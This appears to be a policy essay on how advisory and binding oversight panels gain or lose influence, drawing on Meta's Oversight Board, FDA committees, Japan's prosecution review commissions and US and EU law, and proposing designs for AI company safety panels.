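Eight of the completed recommendations concern transparency. Meta groups them into six entries. In four of those, it quotes a test that the board set but doesn't show that it passed. One recommendation followed Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts. The board wanted Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would count the recommendation as implemented when Meta supplied a list of these former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access in that time. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy,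 described improvements to the application process, and marked the recommendation complete.

Another test required a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta marked this recommendation complete as well. It reported that it had gathered feedback and made changes, but gave no survey result.

Meta labels all eight as implemented "in part", so it does not claim to have done everything the board asked. "Complete" seems to mean that the company has finished what it intends to do. Privacy may be a good reason to withhold a list of researchers. A reader can still see what is missing by comparing the board's test with Meta's answer, but anyone who reads only the totals will count these cases as successes. The sixty-day deadline can't prevent this because it covers only Meta's first answer, not the work that follows.

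### Community Notes

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta did not consult the board beforehand, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. The duty to respond could not prevent this bypass because there was no advice to answer.

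In April, the board ruled on individual cases and attached 17 recommendations about Meta's policy changes. According to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), these included better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment. Meta then had to answer the recommendations publicly, but it had already announced the new policy and begun to carry it out.

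In November 2025 Meta asked the Oversight Board which factors might justify leaving a country out when Community Notes expanded abroad, and how to weigh them against each other, according to the board's *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025). Meta did not ask whether to expand at all. The board answered in March 2026 with *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, which warned of significant risks under repressive governments, around some elections and during conflicts. Meta's response page, *Community Notes PAO*, marks the first recommendation as "implementing in part".

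In September Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said that some of these countries had the risk factors it had described, and that it had not yet received the first report it had requested on how Meta would assess each country. It also credited Meta with following its advice to test carefully before a wider launch, so Meta overrode the Board's advice at most in part.

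According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the tests could lead Meta to replace professional fact-checking in those countries. The board objected that Meta had previously told it the two programmes served distinct purposes. Once a decision-maker has explained herself, she may find it harder to give a different explanation later. Acceptance rates don't measure this benefit of a duty to respond.

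The board's follow-up has not always succeeded. After problems in Brazil's 2022 election, it asked Meta to measure how well its election safeguards worked and to publish the results. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta still published only broad activity figures, such as the number of accounts removed, and no measure of effectiveness. The board also criticised recent mistakes, including restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president during an election. It had no binding order to enforce, so it could only repeat its request in public.

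### Should AI companies copy the board?

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should set up similar bodies. They were responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that called for legislation and stronger self-governance. They agree that laws are necessary, but think that legislators move too slowly to keep up with AI. They also object that the "constitution" of principles Anthropic has published for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism.

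The proposed body would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. They would judge specific decisions against standards that the company could not change for its own convenience, and publish their reasons. Some verdicts would be binding and others advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

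This design is in some ways stronger than that of the board they sit on. Meta has committed money to the board only through 2028, which falls short of irrevocable funding. They acknowledge that the board is "far from perfect" and that content moderation differs from AI governance, but they believe the problem of constraining private power is the same. As members, they also have an interest in the board's reputation.

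The main weakness of the analogy is that the board's binding power covers narrow questions. Meta says that people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. Even if the true rate were a thousand times lower than 0.1%, Meta would still wrongly remove hundreds of thousands of items every quarter. The board has issued a little over 200 decisions in more than five years. Its rulings can matter a great deal to the people involved, but the board can affect most users only through its recommendations.

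Meta also loses very little by obeying a ruling on a post. A company that restores a post when told to might still refuse to delay a product worth billions of dollars. So the board's record on posts is weak evidence that an AI company would obey a binding verdict on the release of a model.

The closest equivalent to what the board does now would be a body that decides whether an AI company was right to ban a user, or whether its chatbot should have refused a request. Such a body could protect users from unfair treatment. It would not decide what the company trains or when it releases a model, but Yoshino and Lemos want AI's "architectural decisions" to face at least as much accountability as Meta's decisions about content. The board can only advise Meta on the comparable decisions, which concern products and policies.

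A release decision would be easy enough to put to a binding vote, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But a panel would need to see the test results and rule before the release, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it. The Oversight Board usually reviews a post after Meta has acted, when Meta can still restore a post it should not have removed. Ruling before a release requires much more access and speed than reviewing posts does.

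Defenders of the board can reply that its advice matters too. Just Security argues that the board can be a meaningful check on platform power, citing the board's advisory opinion on Community Notes. Rulings on posts may also make the advice stronger, because the board learns from each case how a policy works and can use the case to recommend changes publicly. But the board has had trouble getting its advice carried out. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported that the board acknowledged frustrations when it reviewed its first five years.

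An AI company could adopt a duty to respond to recommendations while still making every decision itself. It could improve on Meta's version by borrowing from the transport rules. For each recommendation it accepted, it would publish a timetable and later explain any deadline it missed. The panel would decide when the work was complete.

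## How panels lose influence without being overruled

A duty to respond to a panel's advice applies only once the panel has given it. A decision-maker who expects unwelcome advice can often prevent it by not consulting the panel or by changing who sits on it. She then has no advice to override, so she does not have to publish reasons for overriding it. The best-documented cases come from US health agencies and technology companies, though it is not always clear that avoiding advice was the motive.

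### Asking less often

Before the FDA approves a drug that has never been marketed, it must either refer the drug to an advisory committee or write a summary of its reasons for not doing so, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. Over the 2010s the agency increasingly chose the second option. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last decade* (Craven, 2022) reports a study by Daval and colleagues of the 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Committees had reviewed 114 of them, or 24%, and the share fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. *No more FDA adcomm votes* (Brennan, 2023) reports that drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021.

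The duty to write down reasons did not prevent the decline. The researchers found that the FDA had offered only a broad rationale for its choices, and they questioned whether it had stable criteria for referring a drug. It is also easier for an official to skip a committee than to override it, because no panel of experts has gone on record against her.

Committees may have lost less influence than these figures suggest. If the FDA mainly stopped referring drugs that everyone expected to pass, it would still have heard most of the objections. Approvals after a negative vote offer a rough check. The researchers counted six in the first half of the period and four in the second, a much smaller decline than in referrals, so the FDA was still sending some contentious drugs to committees. But ten cases are very few, and nobody can count the objections that committees would have raised to drugs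 they never saw.

In 2025 FDA leaders questioned whether advisory committees should review individual drugs at all. George Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre, said in September that such meetings were redundant and took a great deal of work. "I don't think they're needed," he said, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He later appeared to retreat from this position, and he left the agency in November. The FDA held seven committee meetings that year, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, and went against the committee's advice after three of the seven. These figures are from the investment bank Jefferies, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

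The FDA tried another format that summer, convening two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called both one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, told BioSpace that the organisers didn't seem to want any real difference of opinion. An agency can cite such an event as proof that it consulted experts, even though it never took the question to a standing committee.

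The FDA convened no advisory committee on a drug application for nine months after July 2025. Consultants quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* suggested causes besides hostility to outside advice, such as staff shortages and tighter limits on experts with industry ties. The drug centre had also gone through five heads in 16 months. Meetings on drug applications resumed in spring 2026. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) reports that the new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then restored the routine use of committees.

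A committee may still lack members after it is restored. The FDA's gene therapy committee had only four standing members in late July, days before it was due to discuss two treatments that the agency had previously rejected. The FDA had until two days before each meeting to name the other participants. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that filling every seat was different from "having the right people in those seats".

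A panel is safer from this kind of neglect if it can choose some of its own questions, as Meta's Oversight Board does when it selects appeals. Daval and colleagues proposed a weaker safeguard, in which the FDA would publish its criteria for referral so that the public could check each decision against them. An AI company could also let its safety panel examine a random tenth of the decisions not referred to it, so that the chief executive could never be sure a decision would escape review.

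### Replacing the members

A decision-maker who can choose a new panel may get one that agrees with her on every question, so there will be no overrides on record. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, removed all 17 of the committee's members and chose replacements. He argued that the previous administration had appointed all of them, and that he could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

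This argument has some force, because voters had elected a new government and outgoing officials can obstruct their successors by filling a panel just before they leave. But the committee could only advise, so the CDC could have rejected its recommendations and explained why. Replacing the members let Kennedy present his change of policy as the advice of experts instead.

At its first meeting, later that month, the new committee advised against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. It later weakened the general recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines. In December it voted to stop recommending that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative for the virus.

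The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a balanced membership, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy barred 13 of the appointees from serving and set aside votes the committee had taken under Kennedy, including those on hepatitis B and COVID-19. He also blocked a CDC decision to cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children. The government appealed only the bar on the 13 appointees.

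The case shows that courts can protect a panel's membership even when its advice binds nobody. But the order left the committee with too few members to act. By early October it had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings, so it could not issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. The government blamed the order, because any new appointee would probably need the court's approval. Raymond reported that at the appeal hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained what legal authority he had to block the appointees. While the seats stay empty, the committee cannot give the CDC new advice to follow or override.

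Staggered terms make it harder to replace a panel suddenly. If 17 members each served four years and their terms expired at even intervals, about four seats would open each year, and a new secretary would need a little over two years to choose a majority of nine. This works only if the secretary cannot dismiss members early without good cause, and if earlier officials filled the seats on schedule. A company could also let outside organisations nominate some members, although it would then have to choose the organisations.

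### Acting before the panel answers

Even a panel with binding power can lose that power if the company acts first. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. According to Microsoft, the two companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

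Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India without first getting the board's approval (Roose, 2024). Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

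Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he told Roose that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead anyway, according to a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test only informally, after a board meeting. She later testified in Musk's suit against OpenAI that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. Directors in that position can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive without knowing what that executive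 has released.

If the Deployment Safety Board's approval was a condition of release, as Kokotajlo's account implies, the board had a veto. The veto had no effect in India because Microsoft already held the model and could offer it to users without the board's approval. The companies may also have disagreed about whether a small test counted as a release. A charter can settle that question by requiring approval before anyone outside the company uses a model. The company could also enforce the requirement technically, for example by having staff who answer to the panel hold a digital key that the model needs to run on public servers.

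The board's late approval also makes the record misleading, because the verdict matches Microsoft's action even though the board gave it after people had already used the model. By then, a refusal could no longer have protected them from the test. Panels should therefore record both when the company acted and when they gave their verdict, and report late approvals separately.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged at the trial that Altman had also released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The jury never decided whether this was true. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable standard for a safety panel, because a company that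 skips a review and suffers no harm may skip the next one too.

### Announcing a plan over the panel's head

A chief executive can also put pressure on a panel by announcing a plan before the panel has considered it. On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it was developing taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings. Its AI ethics board had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones by police. The board had not reviewed the much broader plan for schools, though members later said they had pleaded with the company, before the announcement, to pull back.

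Within days of the announcement, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project. He said he had wanted to start a public discussion and regretted that nine members had resigned before the company could address their questions.

Announcing a plan makes it harder to abandon. Suppose the drones would bring Axon $2 million in profit, and dropping them after a public announcement would cost it $5 million in embarrassment. Before the announcement, advice could stop the project if ignoring the advice would cost Axon more than $2 million. Afterwards, that cost would have to exceed $7 million. But the announcement also told the public about the plan, and many people outside Axon objected too, so it is difficult to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause.

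Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council instead of rebuilding the old board, and it kept developing the kinds of products that board had examined. In 2019 the old board had advised against face recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon had agreed to hold off. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list. The technology had improved, so the former members might have changed their advice, but they no longer had a formal role in the decision.

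A panel's charter can treat a public announcement as a separate decision, so that the company must consult the panel a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, before announcing a plan. An emergency exception would be hard to avoid, and Smith might well have used one after Uvalde. The charter could at least require a company using the exception to say in the announcement that its panel had not reviewed the plan.

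### Closing the panel

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned that year. Employees and outside critics objected to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Some also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment, and another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying that it could not function as the company had wanted.

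The case is evidence of how weak a new panel's position is. The council had never met, so it had no past work to defend and had given no advice for Google to escape. Google could end it with a short statement. The dispute was also about how Google had chosen the members, so the company might have avoided it by consulting staff on the selection first.

A company can close an internal group even more quietly. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's suit that the company told her in late 2024 it would dissolve her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left, according to Piedmont Exedra. Companies reorganise teams for many reasons, so an outsider who sees only the reorganisation cannot tell whether managers disliked the team's conclusions.

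A panel is harder to close if it has a fixed-term contract and its funding has already been paid into a trust. If the company also had to give six months' notice, the panel could finish its open cases. The contract should also let members publish a final report, since a company gains less from closing a panel to avoid criticism if the closure leads to a critical report.

### When resignation works as a sanction

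Advisers who cannot block a decision can still resign over it. Resignation works mainly through publicity. Customers, employees and investors learn from it that people who knew the company well thought something was seriously wrong. The nine resignations from Axon's board probably had more effect than nine hostile newspaper columns would have, because Axon had chosen these people for their judgment.

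The effect of a resignation depends heavily on its timing. Axon had only announced its drone when members of its ethics board resigned, so Smith could still pause the project. The three FDA advisers who resigned over aducanumab left after the agency had approved the drug, and the approval stood. A threat to resign can therefore be more useful than a resignation if members make it before the decision and the decision-maker believes them. Members can carry out the threat only once, so it suits a dispute over a dangerous release or a serious bypass of the panel better than a routine disagreement.

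Members also have to be free to explain why they left. When Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that barred departing employees from criticising the company. According to Roose, he believed refusing could cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth. OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity and would drop the clause from its standard paperwork. If Kokotajlo had signed, the public might not have learned about the test in India when it did. A panel's members should have a written right to publish their reasons for leaving, with an exception for real trade secrets and dangerous technical details.

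Resignation can also help the decision-maker. Suppose a panel of nine opposes a chief executive by five votes to four. If one critic resigns and the chief executive appoints a supporter, she has a majority of five to four on the next question. The members who care most about a dispute are likely to leave first, so the panel agrees with the decision-maker more often. Campbell testified to a similar concern about OpenAI's board of directors. Two independent directors left after Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, and she worried that their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

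A critic who leaves a panel can still be useful outside it. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* reports that the aducanumab decision prompted Aaron Kesselheim, one of the FDA advisers who resigned, and his co-authors to do the research that documented the fall in referrals. But outside researchers rely on what the agency has published, which they usually see only after the decision.

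The effect of a mass resignation also depends on whether the panel must approve a release or can only object to it. If a company may release a model unless its panel objects, nobody is left to object once every member resigns. If the company needs the panel's approval, it can't release the model until it finds new members. The threat to resign is therefore much stronger when approval is required, though the company can defeat it by quickly appointing replacements. Letting the remaining members or an outside body fill vacancies would prevent that.

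### Why override counts are too low

An invented example shows how much counting overrides can mislead. Suppose a company makes 100 releases, and an independent panel with full information would object to 20 of them. The chief executive refers only 72 releases to her own panel, and the 28 she withholds include 8 of those 20. The table shows what happens to all 20.

| What happens | Releases | Recorded as an override? |
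|---|---|---|
| She does not refer the release | 8 | No |
| She releases first, and the panel approves later | 3 | No |
| Members she has newly appointed approve the release | 5 | No |
| The panel objects and she goes ahead | 1 | Yes |
| The panel objects and she holds the release | 3 | No |

The panel delivered 72 verdicts and she overrode one, so the agreement rate was about 99%. Yet only 3 of the 20 releases that deserved an objection (15%) were held back. Binding power would have changed only one of the other 17 outcomes, because the panel formally objected to only one of those releases.

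A researcher can make the opposite mistake of treating every bypass as a loss of influence for the panel. The chief executive in the example also chose not to send the panel 20 releases that nobody would have objected to, and she may have been right to save its time. The FDA can give the same reason for no longer referring many drugs to its panels.

Random checks can separate harmless omissions from harmful ones. If the panel examined 14 of the 28 unreferred releases, chosen at random, it would find on average 4 that it would have opposed, implying about 8 in all. The effect of replacing members is harder to correct for, because the new panel would judge the sample too. A company could ask former members to review a few of the same cases without seeing the new panel's verdicts, and publish how often the two groups disagreed.

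## What binding power costs and what the law allows

Binding power prevents a chief executive from setting aside a panel's verdict because she disagrees with it, but it does nothing if nobody consults the panel. Companies seldom grant this power, partly to keep control and partly because of objections that deserve a response. Legislatures and courts have also limited who may hold it.

### Arguments about binding boards

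Schuett and colleagues expect an ethics board to reduce risk more if its decisions are binding, and think such a board would be a more credible commitment to safety. They had little experience to draw on, since the only ethics board with binding power they found in 2023 was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on social media posts. They also argue that a board's value depends mostly on its members; a weak panel with binding power can block good decisions as easily as bad ones.

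One drawback of binding power is delay. A board that needs a large majority, or many members present, may fail to reach any decision, and Schuett and colleagues warn that this can bias it towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the company's rules. Suppose a board of nine needs six votes to act and splits five to four over whether to release a model. The four can block the release if the company needs the board's approval, or let it go ahead if the company may proceed unless the board objects.

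A company can limit the delay by setting a deadline. A committee of three might have ten working days to answer. If it didn't answer by then, the company could go ahead with the release, provided it had handed over all its test results on time. The members would have to be available at short notice, unlike Axon's old board, which had only two official meetings a year. A company could still lose customers in those two weeks if a rival released first, but one that spends months training a model can usually plan for a review.

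Binding power can also blur responsibility. Schuett and colleagues note that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board's work. They say this of any board that helps with risk assessments, but teams are probably more tempted to rely on a board that has the final say. Suppose a company's own testers catch 90 of every 100 serious flaws and the board catches half of the rest, so 5 get through. If the testers relax and catch only 80, 10 get through, as many as careful testers would have missed without a board.

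To prevent this, a company could make its chief executive sign a risk assessment before the board sees the model, and hold her responsible for it afterwards. Limiting the board to a veto also helps, because the chief executive remains the person who chose to release the model and can't say that the board made her do it.

Companies may also refuse to create a binding board. Schuett and colleagues expect many to oppose one because it would weaken their power. Suppose six companies in ten would accept an advisory board that stops 15% of dangerous releases, while only one in ten would accept a binding board that stops 80%. If every company attempts the same number of dangerous releases, advisory boards would stop 9% of dangerous releases across all companies, and binding boards would stop 8%. Legislators could prevent companies from refusing by requiring a binding board. Companies might also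 accept a narrower power, such as a veto that lasts for thirty days or covers only models that fail a specified safety test.

A board that can stop a company needs some oversight of its own. Schuett and colleagues leave this problem for later research, but suggest a central body that would oversee several companies' boards. Under public law, a court or a senior official can usually overturn a panel's decision.

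### Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions

Japanese prosecutors have almost complete control over who stands trial. Since 1949, commissions of eleven citizens chosen by lot have reviewed their decisions not to charge people. Victims and others who reported the crime can ask for a review. Commissions can also start reviews themselves, and did so in about 7% of cases up to the end of 2025, according to the Courts of Japan's table *検察審査会の事件の処理状況*.

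Until May 2009 the commissions could only advise. If they disagreed with a decision not to charge someone, prosecutors had to reconsider it but could decline again. A Japanese chart, *刑事訴訟法等の一部を改正する法律について②*, shows the reformed procedure. If at least eight of the eleven members call for a prosecution, prosecutors normally have three months to bring a charge. If they don't, the commission reviews the case again, and must take advice from a lawyer and hear the prosecutor's view. If at least eight members again vote to charge the suspect, a court appoints a lawyer to handle the case instead of the prosecutors.

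A case from the city of Akashi shows what the reform changed. In July 2001 a crush on a footbridge after a fireworks display killed 11 people and injured 247, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. A commission in Kobe called for the prosecution of a senior police officer in 2004 and again in 2005, and prosecutors refused both times. After the reform, the commission took up the case again and forced a prosecution in January 2010. The courts then ended the case without deciding whether he was guilty, because the time limit for charging him had passed.

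The legal scholar Mari Hirayama (平山) compiled yearly figures on what prosecutors did after a commission sent a case back to them (*原不起訴理由別に見た検審バック事件に対する検察官の事後処分*). The table adds up her figures for the years before and after the reform, leaving out 2009 itself.

| | 2001 to 2008 | 2010 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People whose cases a commission sent back | 1,093 | 1,191 |
| People whom prosecutors then charged | 297 (27%) | 203 (17%) |
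| Share charged where prosecutors had thought the evidence too weak | 24% | 15% |
| Share charged where prosecutors had chosen to be lenient | 38% | 29% |

Prosecutors followed just over a quarter of the commissions' findings in the last years of the old system. The rate from 1949 to 2020 is 9%, but two political funding scandals in the 1990s account for 10,230 of the 18,279 people counted. Without those scandals, the rate is about 20%.

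Prosecutors charged people less often after the reform, even though the threat of a forced prosecution should have made them more willing to do so. One reason may be that most findings don't carry that threat. A commission can also find by a simple majority that a decision not to charge was unjustified, and if prosecutors reject that finding, their decision is final. Excluding one of the funding scandals, commissions have made about 6,800 of these weaker findings since 1949, compared with 2,618 that called for a prosecution.

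Prosecutors may also have become less willing to bring doubtful cases because a commission could bring them instead and take the blame for an acquittal, which would be an example of blurred responsibility. But Japan also began using lay judges in serious criminal trials on the day the reform took effect, which could have made prosecutors more cautious. The rate had already dropped to 18% in 2007, so the reform may have had little to do with the decline.

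### Forced prosecutions in court

The commissions have rarely used their new power. By the end of 2025, according to the Courts of Japan, 66 people had reached the second review and commissions had forced the prosecution of 16. For some of the other 50, the review ended for reasons other than a decision in their favour.

*Japan's Reformed Prosecution Review Commission* (Johnson and Hirayama, 2019) examines the first eight cases, several of which had more than one defendant. Courts have convicted at least two people after forced prosecutions: a town mayor for assault and a judo instructor whose pupil suffered a brain injury. If there were no others, the conviction rate would be one in eight. Japanese courts convict more than 99% of the people prosecutors choose to put on trial.

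The best-known acquittals followed the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Prosecutors twice declined to charge three former executives of Tokyo Electric, the plant's operator, but in July 2015 a Tokyo commission forced a trial. The lawyers acting as prosecutors accused the executives of negligence that led to the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients during the evacuation. The main dispute was whether so large a tsunami was foreseeable enough to require the executives to shut the plant down.

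A Tokyo court acquitted all three defendants in 2019. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto final (AFP, *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised*, 2025). The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the year before. The law professor Masahide Maeda thought the decision was what one would expect from earlier rulings on negligence (前田, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, 2025).

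Civil judges disagreed about the same executives. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered the three men and a former company president to pay Tokyo Electric more than 13 trillion yen in a suit brought by shareholders. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the order in June 2025, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Some professional judges therefore shared the commission's view that the executives had a case to answer, although the standard of proof is lower in a civil suit.

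The low conviction rate does not show that commissions are bad at weighing evidence. Prosecutors usually charge only people they are almost sure to convict, and commissions can force a trial only after prosecutors have twice failed to bring a charge. Suppose prosecutors want a 95% chance of conviction and commission members think 40% is enough. Even if everyone estimated the chances perfectly, forced prosecutions would end in conviction less often than ordinary ones. Counting defendants also exaggerates the number of separate failures. Three Tokyo Electric executives and three former presidents of a railway company make up six of the sixteen defendants, and each group faced much the same evidence.

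Still, one in eight would be low even for difficult cases, which suggests that prosecutors were mostly right about what the courts would do. Whether the commissions were wrong to insist on prosecution depends on what a trial is for. The Fukushima trial brought testimony about the company's tsunami forecasts into open court, which has some value whatever the verdict. But it was hard on the defendants, two of whom spent nine years under indictment before the courts cleared them.

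An AI safety panel's mistakes would be harder to count than a commission's. When a commission wrongly sends someone to trial, the court can acquit them. A model that a panel wrongly blocked would get no such trial, and without a release there would be little evidence of how it would behave in public use.

### When American panels can bind

Most outside panels that advise US agencies fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act limits them to advising unless a statute or a presidential directive specifically provides otherwise, and the President or a federal officer must make the decision. An agency head can follow every vote her committee takes, but she can't make its votes binding by her own order.

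Congress can give a panel binding power, but the Constitution then limits who can appoint its members. The President must nominate officials with the most authority, called principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. A department head can appoint inferior officers if Congress allows it, but a Senate-confirmed official must direct and supervise their work.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to the Preventive Services Task Force, sixteen unpaid medical experts who grade services such as cancer screening. Their grades were purely advisory until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most health insurers to cover services with an A or B grade at no cost to the patient. More than 40 services have such a grade.

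Braidwood, a Texas wellness business that objected to the coverage rules, argued that members with this much power were principal officers, so the health secretary could not appoint them. Two lower courts agreed. The appeals court relied on the Affordable Care Act's requirement that members be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". It thought they could not meet this requirement while a politician supervised them.

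The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that the members were inferior officers because the secretary could dismiss them at any time and could block a recommendation before it took effect. Insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly recommended service, which gives the secretary time to review the recommendation, but he cannot force the members to award an A or B grade. The majority read "independent" mainly as a warning against undue influence from members' universities, hospitals and professional associations.

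The ruling preserved the task force's binding power by confirming how much control the secretary has over it. In July 2025, days after the decision, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used some of that control to postpone the task force's next meeting.

Congress could give a similar panel more protection. The ruling cites an earlier case about patent judges, whom the government could dismiss only for good cause. They still counted as inferior officers because a superior could review their decisions. So Congress could bar a secretary from dismissing a panel over an unwelcome verdict, as long as the secretary could openly reverse the verdict. Congress could also have the President nominate the members and the Senate confirm them, but that process can be slow and gives politicians more say over who serves.

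### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

European law limits how much discretion a binding panel can have. In the 1950s the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let separate bodies run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal and charged steelmakers for it. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the charges. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", subject to its own supervision and to review by the courts. The institution could not delegate discretion wide enough to make economic policy. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, argues that EU courts have since loosened this rule without abandoning it.

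A case about short selling, which means betting that a share price will fall, shows how far they have moved. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) describes a post-crisis regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority intervene in national markets with legally binding measures. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion, but the Court of Justice upheld the power in 2014. According to Simoncini, the judges accepted some discretion where a decision needed professional expertise, because the regulation set conditions for using the power and courts could review it. The agency's measures also expired after three months unless it renewed them.

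The doctrine applies to powers that EU institutions delegate, so it would not stop a private company from binding itself to a panel's verdicts. But it would matter if EU lawmakers wanted to let an expert panel block dangerous AI models. A power to stop any model that fails a named test would be easier to defend than a power to stop any model the panel considers too risky. The narrower power might also be less useful, since the panel is most needed for dangers that no existing test measures.

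EU lawmakers can give an agency a larger role if an institution formally approves its decisions. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, decided to sell the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander for one euro. Simoncini writes that the European Commission approved the decision less than an hour later. Shareholders and creditors who lost their investments sued, claiming that the Commission had rubber-stamped the decision.

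The EU's General Court ruled against them in 2022. It found that the Commission had taken part informally in the agency's work and could therefore make an informed choice. It also allowed the Commission to rely on the agency's reasons without writing its own. Simoncini cites two scholars who question this reasoning. Filipe Brito Bastos objects that the agency's reasons cannot show whether the Commission made its own judgment. Merijn Chamon points out that in *Meroni* the executive had an observer with a veto at meetings of the bodies running the scrap scheme, and the judges still found the arrangement unlawful.

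On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the technical parts of such a decision are inseparable from the discretionary ones. Anyone challenging it must therefore challenge the Commission's approval, not the agency's decision. The ruling makes clear who is legally responsible, but when the Commission approves a bank sale within an hour, it probably leaves most of the real authority with the agency.

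### How a company can bind itself

Schuett and colleagues also note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer to an ethics board. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board of directors manages a company's business unless the corporate statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors can ask a safety panel for advice at any time, but if they only pass a resolution promising to obey it, they or their successors can repeal the resolution at the next meeting.

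A charter term is the most direct way to make the promise last. It can give the panel a decision that would otherwise belong to the directors, such as whether to release a model above a certain level of capability. Under the Delaware statute, whoever receives a board power this way also takes on its duties. This partly answers the worry about blurred responsibility, but it could deter outside experts who do not want to be sued over a release.

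A company can also issue special shares to the panel, or to a trust that acts for it. The shares can carry a veto over named actions, or they can carry the right to elect directors, as Anthropic's do for its trustees. Electing directors gives a panel no direct say over a release, but it lets the panel help choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive.

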